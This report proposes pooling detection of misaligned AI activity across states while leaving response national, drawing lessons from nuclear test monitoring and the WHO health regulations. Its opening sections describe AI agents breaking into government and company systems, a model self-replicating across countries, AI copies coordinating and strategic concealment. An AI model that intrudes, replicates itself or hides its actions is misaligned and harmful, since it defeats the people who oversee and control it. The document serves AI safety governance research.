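# Shared detection and national response as an early-warning system for misaligned AI

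## Sharing detection while each state keeps its own response

In shared detection with distributed response, several states pool what they observe about a common threat, while each decides for itself whether and how to act on a warning. Governments already work this way against secret nuclear tests, epidemics and missile launches. For example, a seismic station in one country helps alert a hundred others to a tremor, and none of them has to respond in a particular way. The opposite arrangement is a central authority that can order states or companies to act, or can act in their place.

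Researchers have begun to propose the same division of labour for a newer threat, artificial intelligence (AI) systems that act against the intentions of the people who build and run them. Such a system could operate in several countries at once, so one government might see only part of its activity. But few governments would let a foreign body switch off their data centres.

### What the warning would be about

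Misaligned AI activity means actions by an AI system in pursuit of aims that its developers and operators did not intend. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert survey chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, uses a broader definition, under which a system is misaligned if it tends to behave in ways that conflict with the intentions of developers, users, specific communities or society as a whole, depending on the context. The broader definition is a problem for a warning system that states share, because it can include espionage. If one government orders an AI system to break into another's ministries, the system conflicts with the victim's intentions but does what its operator wants. The narrower definition excludes such cases, though a victim looking at the first traces of an intrusion will often be unable to tell whether it is espionage or misaligned activity.

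A case from September 2026 shows misaligned activity crossing a border. The American company OpenAI was testing agents, AI systems that use software tools to carry out tasks on their own. *OpenAI's Agents Went Rogue and Broke Into Government Systems Across Three Continents* (YAC News, 2026) reports that one of them reached non-public files on an internal Australian government server and wrote files there, and that Australia began a forensic investigation.

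Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer reliably constrain or stop an AI system. Published definitions broadly agree on this but differ considerably on how severe the situation must be. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) requires only that developers can no longer reliably predict or steer the system's behaviour. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) requires that the system operate outside human control "with no clear path to regaining control". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* has the strictest definition: the system is outside anyone's control, and regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. Gruetzemacher (2026) adopts this definition in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*.

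The choice of definition affects how early a network can give warning. If an agent strays during a test and its developer then switches it off, the incident could count under the first definition but would not count under the last. A network that reported only incidents meeting the last definition would probably give its first warning too late for anyone to use. It makes more sense to watch for misaligned activity in general and treat loss of control as the outcome to prevent. Even then, the network may miss some cases. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also recognises a passive kind of loss of control, in which people hand over so many decisions to AI that their own control wears away. This happens gradually, so there is no single event to detect.

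### Six steps from threat to containment

Gruetzemacher divides the handling of an incident into detection, verification, response and recovery, much as a cybersecurity manual would. These stages are enough for a single organisation, but when many governments are involved it helps to divide the first three further, since a different party can be responsible for each part.

| Step | What happens | Central version | National version |
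|---|---|---|---|
| Observation | Someone records a trace of the event | An international body runs its own sensors | States and companies run the sensors |
| Pooling | The records come together | One centre collects them and sends them to all members | States swap records with partners they choose |
| Attribution | Analysts establish what caused the event and who is responsible | The centre publishes a finding | Each government draws its own conclusion |
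| Alarm | Someone formally declares that the event has crossed an agreed threshold | One official or board declares it for everyone | Each government declares its own |
| Decision | Someone chooses a response | A council votes and binds its members | Each government chooses |
| Action | Someone carries the response out, for instance by shutting down a data centre | An international agency does it or orders it | National agencies do it on their own territory |

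Shared detection with distributed response determines who handles the stages at either end of this table. Pooling is joint, even where the sensors stay in national hands, and each state decides and acts for itself. Attribution and alarm could be either joint or national, and most of the interesting differences between real arrangements are in these two stages.

Identifying who is responsible for an attack can take much longer than detecting it, even when everyone cooperates. In July 2026, the AI platform Hugging Face disclosed an attack by an autonomous AI agent without knowing who was responsible, and OpenAI announced five days later that the models were its own (The Record, *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*).

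A shared alarm needs a threshold. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a study for the research organisation RAND, found no clear threshold at which a loss-of-control incident should trigger an emergency response. *AI Loss of Control Risk*, from the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, has since offered a five-level scale. At Level 2, isolated incidents appear in systems that customers are using, or several research findings point to the same warning sign. Level 3 is a consistent pattern across different deployments. Level 4 involves widespread incidents, measurable harm and evidence of strategic concealment. At Level 5, control mechanisms have failed and corrections no longer work. Ritika Verma, one of the scale's designers, explained in IST's *Q&A* (2026) that the line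 between Levels 3 and 4 depends on whether people can still reverse the situation. A shared alarm would therefore presumably have to sound at Level 3, on evidence that some governments will find weak.

*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) tests a threshold on ten incidents. Its flowchart uses eight criteria to sort each incident as "escalate" if states need to coordinate, "alert" if the information is worth sharing, or "discard" if no international response is needed. Five incidents came out as escalate, two as alert and three as discard. The one loss-of-control case, strategic misalignment by an autonomous agent, was rated only an alert. More broadly, the paper finds that a trigger works only if someone holds the data it requires and the parties agree on what the terms mean. A badly built first step therefore makes the fourth fail, however carefully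 diplomats draft the threshold.

### One defence or many

The first argument for centralizing all six steps is speed and geography. *AI models can hack computers and self-replicate onto new machines* (Min, 2026) describes an experiment by the American group Palisade Research. From a single prompt, a small model made by the Chinese company Alibaba broke into one computer after another and installed a working copy of itself on each. It had spread across machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India when the researchers stopped it after 2 hours and 41 minutes. They had asked the model to copy itself and had planted the security holes, so the experiment is evidence of how fast and how far a model can spread, not of misalignment. The model also made a working copy in only 33% of attempts. Still, each of the four governments would have had only part of the event within its borders, and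 under three hours leaves little time for foreign ministries to speak by phone, let alone negotiate.

Copies of one system might also act in concert. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) treats this mathematically, with "lineages" of AI instances that grow at different rates over successive generations. In the basic model each instance chooses independently whether to stay aligned with people or to direct itself, and a lineage can keep a mixture of the two as a hedge against bad luck. The variant with coordination makes every instance in a generation take the same action, choosing alignment with probability *f*. The lineage's long-run growth rate is then

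*f* × A + (1 − *f*) × B,

where A is the average logarithm of growth in a generation that aligns and B the same average for a generation that does not. This is a straight line in *f*. Growth is therefore fastest at one end or the other, with *f* = 1 if A is larger and *f* = 0 if B is larger, and a mixture never does best. Alignment becomes all-or-nothing, and it is harder to sustain than among independent copies. The model assumes the coordination and does not show that real systems will coordinate. If they did, governments could find themselves facing every copy at once while they were still bargaining over who should deal with the first.

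*Divide-and-Conquer Dynamics in AI-Driven Disempowerment* (2023) models a contest between a movement that resists the replacement of people by AI and one that promotes it. If the promoters are strong enough, the resisters are most likely to win as a single bloc, and their chance of winning falls towards zero as they split into more parts. States are not social movements, and the result covers only a sufficiently strong opponent, so it is better treated as an illustration of the argument for unity than as evidence for it. Gruetzemacher reaches a similar conclusion on legal grounds. An incident may begin in one state, but once a system has entrenched itself around the world, governments must either coordinate or violate one another's sovereignty.

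One dissenting view is that separate defenders might manage well enough. *The strategy-stealing assumption* (paulfchristiano, 2019), a forum post by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, sets out the idea that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to gain influence over the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans could use an analogous one and gain about as much. If that holds, many groups with trustworthy AI could each keep their share of influence without a common command. In a reply to the post, Wei Dai doubted the assumption because people make mistakes that a deferential AI will respect, and because they cannot copy a strategy too subtle for them to understand. If the assumption fails, Dai wrote, coordinating the world's governments is one of the things that might make more sense to attempt.

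The case against a central defence is that it would concentrate dangerous powers in one organisation. Gruetzemacher's containment measures for a hostile AI system begin with closer monitoring and isolating particular targets, then escalate to shutting down networks and denying the system computing power. The last measures are switching off electricity and production, where decision-makers accept catastrophic collateral damage to avoid something worse. Few organisations would be as powerful as one that could do all this in any country, and whoever captured it would gain its powers. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that AI could in any case concentrate almost all global power in a single country, company or even person, for example through automated soldiers and police that never refuse an order. It includes people already in office among those who might attempt this.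 A world authority against rogue AI would give them another institution to seize, and would give a misaligned AI system a single institution to deceive or break into.

So a divided defence may be too slow and too patchy, and a united one may be as dangerous as the threat.

### The split as a middle way

Sharing detection alone is an attempt to get some of the benefit of unity without concentrating power. This makes some economic sense because detection is closer to what economists call a best-shot good, where one good sensor can serve everybody. Containment is closer to a weakest-link good, since a copy of the AI survives if any one state leaves it running. The scheme's weakness is that it pools only detection, which is easier to pool, and leaves containment to each state.

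Two proposals from 2026 differ on whether shared detection needs a new international body. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) would rely on national coordinators, such as the UK AI Security Institute and the EU AI Office, rather than a world body. People who find signs of trouble inside an AI company, such as a system trying to copy itself out or avoid oversight, would send a structured report to a coordinator, which would pass it to working groups that already know their part of the response. The coordinators would deal with one another through mutual-recognition agreements and a common reporting format. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) proposes a new federated international body for early warning. It would work mainly from openly available evidence and stay independent of AI developers and of any single country's jurisdiction.

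To count as a middle way, either design would have to get a usable warning to every member within about an hour, judging by the Palisade experiment. Even this may not be enough, because Gruetzemacher expects that some incidents could happen too fast for humans to decide how to respond. For accidental incidents, such as AI systems interacting too quickly for anyone to supervise, he recommends automatic circuit-breakers, which states and companies would install beforehand, modeled on trading halts in stock markets. A state can own its circuit-breakers, so automation does not by itself require a central authority.

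The network would also have to produce a common picture, meaning an account of what is happening that all members receive and know the others have received. Suppose one government abruptly cuts its network links to a neighbour. If the neighbour has the same account of a spreading AI system, and knows that the first government has it too, the cut looks like a precaution. Without that knowledge, it could look like the start of a cyberattack. Rivals must also believe the account, which will be hard to achieve while a few companies in one or two countries hold much of the best evidence. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* proposes, as one safeguard, that the working group on loss of control be independent of whichever laboratory submitted the report.

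The central body must have no power to command. It may collect and analyse information and perhaps declare an alarm. If it can order a shutdown, it becomes a central authority, and every objection to a central defence applies to it.

States have run four main kinds of arrangement roughly like this for decades. All four leave the response largely to governments, but they differ in who owns the sensors, who sees the data and who declares the alarm.

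- Under the treaty banning nuclear tests, host countries own most of the monitoring stations, every member state can see the data, and no one declares an alarm for the rest, since each state judges for itself whether a tremor was a bomb.
- Under the International Health Regulations, states run their own disease surveillance and report to the World Health Organization (WHO), which shares information with other states and whose director-general declares an international emergency.
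- The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) sends its own inspectors and cameras into nuclear facilities, keeps most of what they record confidential, and relies on a board of member governments to declare that a state has broken its commitments.
- In intelligence and warning alliances, such as the Five Eyes group of Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States, members own the sensors, share the results only with partners they trust, and raise their own alarms.

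## Nuclear test monitoring, where states share sensors and judge for themselves

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which opened for signature in 1996, bans all nuclear explosions, whatever their size or purpose. It has never entered into force because all 44 countries that took part in the negotiations and had nuclear reactors at the time must first ratify it. The treaty's organisation in Vienna, the CTBTO (2026), counts 178 ratifications, but the treaty still needs ratification from nine of those 44, including the United States, China and Russia. The signatories fund a provisional version of the organisation, which has sent them data from a worldwide network of sensors since 1999. They have therefore shared detection for more than 25 years without being able to use the treaty's procedures for acting on a suspected explosion.

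### The sensors

The full network will have 321 stations, along with 16 laboratories that analyse air samples.

| Type of station | Number planned | What it records |
|---|---|---|
| Primary seismic | 50 | Waves in the ground, sent to Vienna without a break |
| Auxiliary seismic | 120 | Waves in the ground, sent when Vienna asks |
| Infrasound | 60 | Sound in the air too low for people to hear |
| Hydroacoustic | 11 | Sound in the oceans |
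| Radionuclide | 80 | Radioactive particles in the air and, at 40 stations, radioactive gases |

By February 2026 the CTBTO had certified 307 of these 337 facilities. In October it certified another, an infrasound station in Antarctica. The University of Alaska Fairbanks' *UAF installs final U.S. piece in nuclear treaty monitoring system* reports that about eight tons of equipment went there by ship, and that the station runs on solar power and batteries because every station must be online at least 98% of the time. Upkeep is now a large part of the work. The network reached full hydroacoustic coverage for the first time only in July 2026, according to the CTBTO's *HA08 North repaired*.

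Host countries own and operate the stations. Under the treaty text reproduced in the Government of Canada's *Comprehensive Nuclear Test-Ban Treaty Implementation Act* (1998), the CTBTO's secretariat supervises the network, pays for most of it and may enter a station to check the equipment. The stations also authenticate their data so that other members can trust records from a rival's territory.

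### From a tremor to a bulletin

When something shakes the ground at a remote test site, the nearest stations detect the waves within minutes and send the data to the International Data Centre in Vienna. According to CTBTO's *Waveform data processing and analysis*, software then analyses each station's record separately, noting the time, size and direction of every disturbance. Next, it works out which signals at different stations came from the same event, which is hard because there are typically more than 100 earthquakes a day.

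Member states receive the first automatic list of events within an hour, based only on data from the primary seismic and hydroacoustic stations. The software then requests records from selected auxiliary stations to improve the estimated locations, and adds the infrasound data, which arrive later because sound travels slowly through air. A second list follows within four hours of the first recording and a third within six.

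No person has looked at the data up to this point, and the lists contain many mistakes. The software sometimes lists events that are not real, merges two events into one, or splits one into two. It also misses events. *Insights on Manually Added Events by IDC Analysts* (2023) reports that about 20% of the events in the analysts' bulletin were absent from the third automatic list. Analysts therefore check every entry and search the records for events that the software missed. Between June 1999 and May 2023, the software listed about 1.27 million events, while the final reviewed bulletins contain about 760,000, according to Qorbani, Wang and colleagues in *25 Years of Seismic, Hydroacoustic, and Infrasound Data Analysis at the CTBTO*. An event must have registered at three or more primary stations to be included in the reviewed bulletin.

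The centre aims to issue the reviewed bulletin within 10 days, and within two days once the treaty is in force. In April 2008, CTBTO's *Data Processing at the International Data Centre* gave two, six and twelve hours for the three automatic lists and four to six days for the reviewed bulletin. Since then, the software has become about twice as fast, but the human review seems to have slowed down. Qorbani and colleagues attribute the slowdown to more and better stations, which pick up more small events, while the number of analysts has hardly grown. At least a fifth of the work now exceeds what the team can handle without outside help.

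After the review, software screens out the events that look natural. Earthquakes typically produce small P-waves, which arrive first, and large S-waves, which arrive later. Explosions usually produce large P-waves and small S-waves. The software also screens out events deeper than anyone can drill, since they cannot be bombs. The rest go into a further bulletin of potentially suspicious events.

Radioactive material takes much longer to detect than an explosion's waves, but waves alone cannot show that the explosion was nuclear. Gas or dust can take up to two weeks to drift to a sensor, and the station then needs two or three days to collect and measure a sample. If the result is abnormal, the centre uses weather data to trace the air back towards its source.

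### Who decides what the tremor was

The data centre never declares that someone has tested a bomb. Under the treaty's protocol (CTBTO, 2023), its products are "without prejudice to final judgements with regard to the nature of any event", and those judgements "shall remain the responsibility of States Parties". Many governments have a national data centre where their own seismologists study the records and advise ministers. To help governments reach their own view, the Vienna centre will run a government's own screening criteria on its bulletins free of charge, and even install that government's software. A state can also ask for expert help with a particular event. The resulting analysis counts as that state's product, although every other member can see it.

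The protocol gives every member "open, equal, timely and convenient access" to all the data, both raw and processed, so a government that distrusts the Vienna centre's analysis can redo it from the original recordings. A small country with no spy satellites receives the same recordings as the United States. By contrast, the IAEA's agreements forbid it to pass on what it learns when inspecting a country's nuclear facilities.

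States have equal access to the data but are not equally able to use it. In *Enforcing the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* (2024), a study for the British research group VERTIC, Chalmers and Wingo point out that governments differ in how well they can analyse the records, and that some have their own satellites and sensors. The treaty lets them use this extra evidence. But a government may be unwilling to share the evidence for fear of revealing how it was obtained, and other governments may not trust what they are shown.

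### What follows a suspicion

If the treaty were in force, a state that suspected another of violating it could first ask for an explanation. It could ask the other government directly, which would have 48 hours to answer, or go through the Executive Council, a body of 51 elected member states, and receive a reply within 96 hours. Chalmers and Wingo think that states have neglected this part of the treaty. They looked at similar procedures in the conventions on chemical and biological weapons and concluded that formal requests attract a lot of public attention, which states can misuse. In their view, it is easier to build confidence out of public view, for instance through voluntary visits to test sites.

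The stronger measure is an on-site inspection. Any member can request one, using the network's data, its own intelligence or both. The accused state has 72 hours to explain itself, and the Council must decide within 96 hours of the request. At least 30 of the Council's 51 members must vote in favour, so 22 can block an inspection by abstaining. The inspectors must reach the country's border within six days of the request. The team reports within 25 days of approval, and the inspection then continues unless a majority of the Council votes to stop it.

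The inspectors work under tight limits. The team can have no more than 40 members, none from the accusing or the accused country. They may search up to 1,000 square kilometres for 60 days, with a possible extension of 70, and they need a separate vote before they can drill. The inspected state may shield secrets unrelated to testing. The Council can penalise a state that makes a frivolous request, for example by charging it for the preparations.

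After an inspection, the member states on the Council, not the secretariat, collectively judge whether there was a breach. The full conference of members can then suspend the offender's rights under the treaty, recommend collective measures or take the matter to the United Nations, but it cannot order any state to impose sanctions.

None of this is available today. The Council will not exist until the treaty enters into force, so nobody can approve an inspection, and no state has a duty to admit one. For now, the CTBTO can only hold practice inspections. Scoop's *Namibia To Host CTBTO's Integrated Field Exercise In 2026* describes plans for one with stand-in inspectors and about 150 tonnes of equipment.

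### North Korea's six tests

The network's best results come from North Korea, where it detected all six declared tests from 2006 to 2017 (CTBTO, 2026). Their magnitudes were 4.1 in 2006, 4.5 in 2009, 4.9 in 2013, 4.8 and 5.1 in 2016, and 6.1 in 2017.

After North Korea's 2006 nuclear test, the first automatic list gave members a good location within two hours, according to CTBTO's *Verification science*. But the test was one of ten events that day that the screening software could not rule out. Governments had to look at the evidence themselves to pick it out. A South Korean station had recorded the large P-waves and small S-waves of an explosion, and North Korea's announcement of the test also helped.

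Radioactive gas later confirmed the finding for two of the six tests. About two weeks after the 2006 test, a station at Yellowknife in northern Canada detected xenon-133, a gas that nuclear explosions produce. A station at Takasaki in Japan detected xenon 55 days after the 2013 test. The other four tests left no clear trace of gas in the network, perhaps because the rock sealed it in. For those tests, the evidence that the explosions were nuclear came mostly from their size, location and North Korea's statements.

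The network can also clear a country of suspicion. In October 2024 it detected two small seismic events in northern Iran. The Seismological Society of America's *Seismologists Are at the Heart of the Next 30 Years* reports that analysis of the waves helped confirm that the events were natural.

### The Russian stations that went quiet

In August 2019 an explosion at a naval missile range near Nyonoksa, in northern Russia, killed at least five people and briefly raised radiation levels in a nearby city. American officials linked it to a nuclear-powered missile. Two days later the Russian radionuclide stations at Dubna and Kirov stopped sending data to Vienna, and two more, at Bilibino and Zalesovo, soon stopped too. The station operators reported communication problems. A Russian deputy foreign minister said that sending radiation data was voluntary. At least two of the stations were transmitting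 again by 20 August.

The explosion was not a nuclear test, so the treaty would not have covered it. But the episode showed that when hosts own the sensors, a government can switch off its own stations just when they would be most useful to others. Until the treaty enters into force, it is also hard to accuse that government of breaking a rule. Losing those stations would matter less for a large underground test, because stations abroad would still record the waves, than for a small release of radioactive material, which may be measurable only close to the source.

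The missing data was noticed, because the data centre monitors whether stations are working and other members can see any gap. A gap looks suspicious, though it could also be an ordinary fault.

### The disputed tremor of June 2020

On 6 February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, a senior American official, accused China of carrying out a secret nuclear test on 22 June 2020. According to NDTV, he said China had hidden the test by "decoupling", which means setting off the bomb in a large underground cavity to weaken the waves that reach the surrounding rock. China denied the accusation and said the United States was looking for a pretext to resume its own testing.

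The CTBTO said the same day that its network had detected no event on the date of the alleged test "consistent with the characteristics of a nuclear weapon test explosion", and that later analysis had not changed this. Eleven days later a second American official, Christopher Yeaw, said the alleged test had taken place at 9:18 Greenwich Mean Time with a magnitude of about 2.75, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*. The CTBTO then said its network had detected two very small seismic events at that time, 12 seconds apart. They were far below the level at which the network can identify a test, which is equivalent to about 500 tonnes of TNT, or 3% of the Hiroshima bomb. The organisation could not assess their cause with confidence from this data alone.

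The two statements are compatible, but anyone who read only the first could easily conclude that the instruments had recorded nothing. *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test*, from the American think tank CSIS, found no sign of seismic activity at China's Lop Nur test site in several geological databases and cited the first statement as further confirmation. Its satellite images neither supported nor disproved the accusation. Arguably the CTBTO would have done better to describe the signals from the start and leave the interpretation to governments, as the treaty intends.

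Independent seismologists could not settle the matter either. Ben Dando of NORSAR, a Norwegian organisation that monitors nuclear tests, told the American broadcaster NPR that the ratio of the different waves was consistent with an explosion. But the signal was weak and came from a single station, so it could still have been natural, and he could neither confirm nor deny a test (Connecticut Public, 2026). The reviewed bulletin includes only events recorded by at least three stations, so a government that read only the bulletins would never have heard of this one. This is a strong practical reason to share raw data, even though the raw data did not resolve the dispute.

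An inspection might have helped if inspectors had arrived quickly. Even then, a single inspection might not have covered both of the CTBTO's estimated locations, which are about 60 kilometres apart, because an inspection area may not extend more than 50 kilometres in any direction. The estimates for such weak signals are rough, though, and the true locations may be closer together. After more than five years, much of the evidence will have gone, because xenon-133 loses half its radioactivity about every five days. The Polish Institute of International Affairs, PISM (2026), concluded that the delay and the lack of an inspection make it hard to decide objectively in favour of either side. It thought that American intelligence probably had high confidence in its finding, but that outsiders could not exclude a mistake without seeing the classified reports. A large conventional explosion, or a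 permitted experiment with no chain reaction, could have misled the analysts.

The United States maintains that there was a test, China denies it, and the shared data are compatible with both claims. The United States has since returned to improving its own detection. *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) describes an American experiment with conventional explosives that should make muffled tests easier to recognise.

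### Why the arrangement works for larger tests

Nuclear tests are unusually well suited to shared detection because a large underground explosion sends waves through the whole planet, and no government can stop them at its border. If one host switches off its stations, others still record the explosion. States can muffle a small test by setting it off in an underground cavity, as the United States alleges China did, but bigger bombs need bigger cavities, which makes this harder. Chalmers and Wingo cite a 2012 American estimate that a state wanting to be 90% sure of evading the seismic network would have to keep its test below about 100 tons. They add that very small tests may be enough to check an old weapon design, but significant new designs would probably need larger ones. The tests that the network is most likely to miss are therefore probably the least useful to a violator.

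It also helps that the treaty's rule is simple. A state complies if it sets off no nuclear explosions, and there are no quotas or routine declarations to argue over. The treaty does not specify exactly when an experiment becomes an explosion, but the nuclear powers seem to have settled on "zero yield", which the United States takes to mean no self-sustaining chain reaction. A laboratory could cross that line by accident, and distant seismometers would probably not detect it. But for anything the size of the North Korean tests, governments agree on what they are looking for, so they can debate the evidence without first debating the rule.

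Equal access to raw data matters most when governments do not trust one another. China and other states can judge the seismic record for themselves and do not have to accept a reading by the United States or by officials in Vienna. However, the system has no way to settle a disagreement when the record is weak, as it was for 2020. Some members have another reason to keep sending data, since the same stations help with earthquake monitoring and tsunami warnings. This may be part of why the network has lasted so long without a treaty in force.

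A misaligned AI system produces no known equivalent of a seismic wave, and it could spread while analysts are still working. A nuclear explosion is over before the first list goes out, so a slow analysis may lose some evidence but does not give the explosion time to spread. The first automatic list would just about meet the one-hour deadline that the Palisade experiment suggests for AI, but the analysts' corrections could arrive up to ten days later.

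## The health regulations, where states report and the WHO sounds the alarm

A seismic station can record an explosion on another continent, but no foreign instrument can detect a few unexplained deaths in a provincial hospital. Local doctors and nurses notice them first, and other countries depend on the government there to report them, as the International Health Regulations require. The World Health Assembly, the WHO's assembly of member states, adopted the current version in 2005, after China was slow to report SARS, a new and often fatal lung infection. It came into force in 2007 and covers nearly every country.

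The older version of the regulations applied only to a few diseases, such as cholera, plague and yellow fever. The current version covers any event that could spread disease between countries, even if nobody yet knows the cause.

### What a state must report

Every state designates a National Focal Point, an office that the WHO can reach at any hour. When officials learn of a possible threat, they apply the decision procedure in Annex 2 of the regulations. They must always report smallpox, SARS, polio caused by the wild virus, and human influenza of a new subtype, even if there is only one case. For any other event that might concern foreign countries, they answer four questions:

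1. Is the effect on public health serious?
2. Is the event unusual or unexpected?
3. Is there a significant risk of international spread?
4. Is there a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade?

Two yes answers are enough to require a notification, so eleven of the sixteen possible sets of answers lead to a report. States must always apply the questions to some diseases, including cholera, yellow fever and Ebola, but they need not report a case with fewer than two yes answers.

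The fourth question is odd because it concerns the behaviour of other governments. A state may have to report an event partly because its neighbours are likely to overreact to it.

Researchers have since modelled criteria for escalating AI incidents on Annex 2, so it matters whether different officials reach the same answer when they use it. In *Should this event be notified to the World Health Organization?* (2011), Haustein, Hollmeyer and colleagues asked the focal points of 193 countries to judge ten fictitious events, and 74% replied. On the six events that most focal points would have reported, a median of 80% agreed, but they were split almost evenly on the other four. They also agreed well with an expert panel about the events it considered notifiable, but only about half agreed with it about the rest. On paper, then, officials tend to report too much, which is the safer mistake for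 a warning system. However, the fictitious reports did not put a country's tourism and trade at risk, as real ones can.

### Deadlines and unofficial reports

The regulations set a deadline for almost every step.

| Step | Who must act | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Assess reports of an urgent event at home | National authorities | 48 hours |
| Notify the WHO if the event meets the Annex 2 test | The affected state | 24 hours after the assessment |
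| Pass on evidence of a risk abroad, such as an imported case | Any state that finds it | 24 hours, as far as practicable |
| Answer a WHO request to verify a report | The state concerned | 24 hours for a first reply |
| Explain a border measure that significantly disrupts traffic | The state that imposes it | 48 hours |

Under Article 6, as the Council of the European Union reproduces it, a state has 24 hours to notify the WHO after the "assessment of public health information". A virus can therefore spread for weeks in a district with no laboratory before the state misses the deadline.

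Two studies measured how quickly the system works. *Global capacity for emerging infectious disease detection* (Chan et al., 2010) examined all the outbreak reports that the WHO published between 1996 and 2009. It found that the rate at which outbreaks came to light rose by about 7% a year, and the rate of public announcement by about 6%. The regulations were in force for only the last part of that period, so they cannot explain most of the gain. *Measuring Timeliness of Outbreak Response in the World Health Organization African Region, 2017–2019* (Impouma et al., 2020) selected 296 African outbreaks, 232 of which had the dates needed to assess notification. Over the three years, countries became faster at detecting outbreaks but slower at notifying the WHO. The figures do not separate reluctance from slow paperwork, but they suggest that better detection does not by itself make governments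 quicker to share what they find.

Article 9 allows the WHO to use reports from sources other than governments, such as newspapers, doctors and charities, and to protect a source's identity where it has good reason. Its staff use software that searches the internet for signs of outbreaks, and the WHO has long estimated that more than 60% of first reports come from unofficial sources. Before acting on an unofficial report, it must ask the state concerned to verify it. If that state refuses to cooperate and the risk is serious enough, the WHO may share what it knows with other governments, but it has no right to send investigators into a country uninvited.

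This makes concealment less useful, because a government that expects the news to leak within days gains little by keeping quiet and loses the chance to be the first to explain what happened.

### Who declares an emergency

States notify the WHO of events, but only its director-general can sound the alarm by declaring a "public health emergency of international concern". The text enclosed with WHO's *Notification to States Parties of amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024) defines such an emergency as an extraordinary event that puts other states at risk through the international spread of disease and could require a coordinated international response.

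The director-general first consults the affected state. If they agree that there is an emergency, the director-general asks a committee of outside experts what to recommend. If they have not agreed within 48 hours, the committee also advises on whether there is an emergency. The director-general makes the final decision in either case. In July 2022, nine members of the committee on mpox, a viral disease related to smallpox, opposed a declaration and six favoured it, but the director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, declared an emergency. The affected state can argue against a declaration but cannot veto it, which gives the director-general a good deal of power.

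The regulations define the recommendations the WHO issues after an alarm as "non-binding advice" and affirm each state's sovereign right to make its own health laws. During negotiations over the latest amendments, some proposals would have deleted the word "non-binding", as WHO (2023) records in its expert review, but the states kept it.

Under Article 43, a government may go further than the WHO advises if it has scientific grounds and its measures are no more restrictive than necessary. If it refuses entry to travellers, for example, it must give the WHO its reasons. The WHO may ask it to reconsider, but the government faces no fine or other penalty if it declines.

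### The Ebola outbreak of 2026, step by step

The latest declared emergency began in Ituri, a province in the eastern Democratic Republic of the Congo. According to WHO (2026), the first known suspected patient, a health worker, fell ill on 24 April. On 5 May the WHO received an alert about an unidentified illness with high mortality in Mongbwalu, a mining area, where four health workers had died within four days.

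Those facts were probably enough to meet the Annex 2 criteria, and officials did not need to identify the virus first. The deaths were serious, and it is unusual for an unknown illness to kill several hospital staff in a few days, so the answers to the first two questions were yes. The evidence also pointed to yes on the third, since many people travel through the area and Ituri borders Uganda and South Sudan. Once anyone suspected Ebola, foreign travel restrictions were likely too.

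Identifying the virus took another ten days. A response team investigated on 13 May. The provincial laboratory tested 20 samples with a standard Ebola test and found nothing, because that test cannot detect Bundibugyo virus, a rarer relative of the usual Ebola virus. The national laboratory identified it on 15 May, and the Congolese government declared an outbreak the same day. By then there were 246 suspected cases and 80 deaths. The WHO describes a four-week gap between the first symptoms and confirmation, though its dates give about three. The WHO thinks health workers had little reason to suspect Ebola while other infections with similar symptoms were circulating. Fighting in the province also made it harder to move samples and investigators.

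Uganda confirmed its first case on 15 May as well. The patient had travelled from Congo, entered a private hospital on 11 May and died three days later. A second traveller, with no apparent link to the first, tested positive in Kampala on 16 May.

Tedros declared an emergency early on 17 May, after consulting both health ministers. WHO's *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) gives his reasoning under the legal definition. The event was extraordinary because eight of the first 13 samples were positive, which suggested a much larger outbreak than anyone had recorded, and because this virus had no approved vaccine or treatment. The outbreak had already crossed a border, and it required international coordination, at least to establish how far it had spread.

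In remarks published by WHO (2026), Tedros acknowledged that he was the first director-general to declare an emergency before convening the expert committee. The committee met on 19 May and agreed with him. When he made the declaration, WHO staff were still following up the official notification with the two countries' focal points. He did not have to wait for these formalities, and raised the alarm two days after the laboratory result. Most of the delay was in the first step, when people were dying of a disease nobody had identified.

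### Late alarms in 2014 and 2020

The WHO took far longer to sound the alarm in 2014. The West African Ebola epidemic began in Guinea in December 2013, and the Guinean authorities announced it in March 2014. It soon spread to Liberia and Sierra Leone. In June the charity Médecins Sans Frontières said that the epidemic was out of control, but the WHO did not declare an emergency until 8 August, when almost 1,000 people had died.

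The WHO delayed even though it had enough information to act. The Associated Press later obtained internal messages showing that senior WHO officials had resisted a declaration in June, partly because it might anger the affected countries and damage their economies. An independent panel that reviewed the WHO's performance in 2015 called the delays unjustifiable. The epidemic eventually killed more than 11,000 people. Nobody can say how many would have lived if the WHO had raised the alarm in June, but the episode shows that fear of harm to the reporting state can influence both that state and the organisation that receives its report.

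The first weeks of COVID-19 are a better test of unofficial detection. On 30 December 2019 ProMED, a service through which specialists share news of outbreaks, circulated a report of unexplained pneumonia in Wuhan, China. The next day, the WHO's search software found the story, and its office in China found a notice on the website of Wuhan's health commission. The WHO asked China to verify the reports on 1 January. China provided information on 3 January, although the regulations allow only 24 hours for a reply. The WHO alerted other governments on 5 January.

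The expert committee met on 22 and 23 January and could not agree on whether the outbreak was an emergency. Tedros waited for it to meet again and declared one on 30 January, by which time the virus had reached 18 other countries. The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, which the WHO set up at its members' request, concluded in 2021 that the outbreak had probably met the criteria by 22 January. The committee's indecision thus delayed the declaration by about a week. The panel was at least as critical of the many governments that did little in February, after the declaration.

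### How South Africa paid for reporting Omicron

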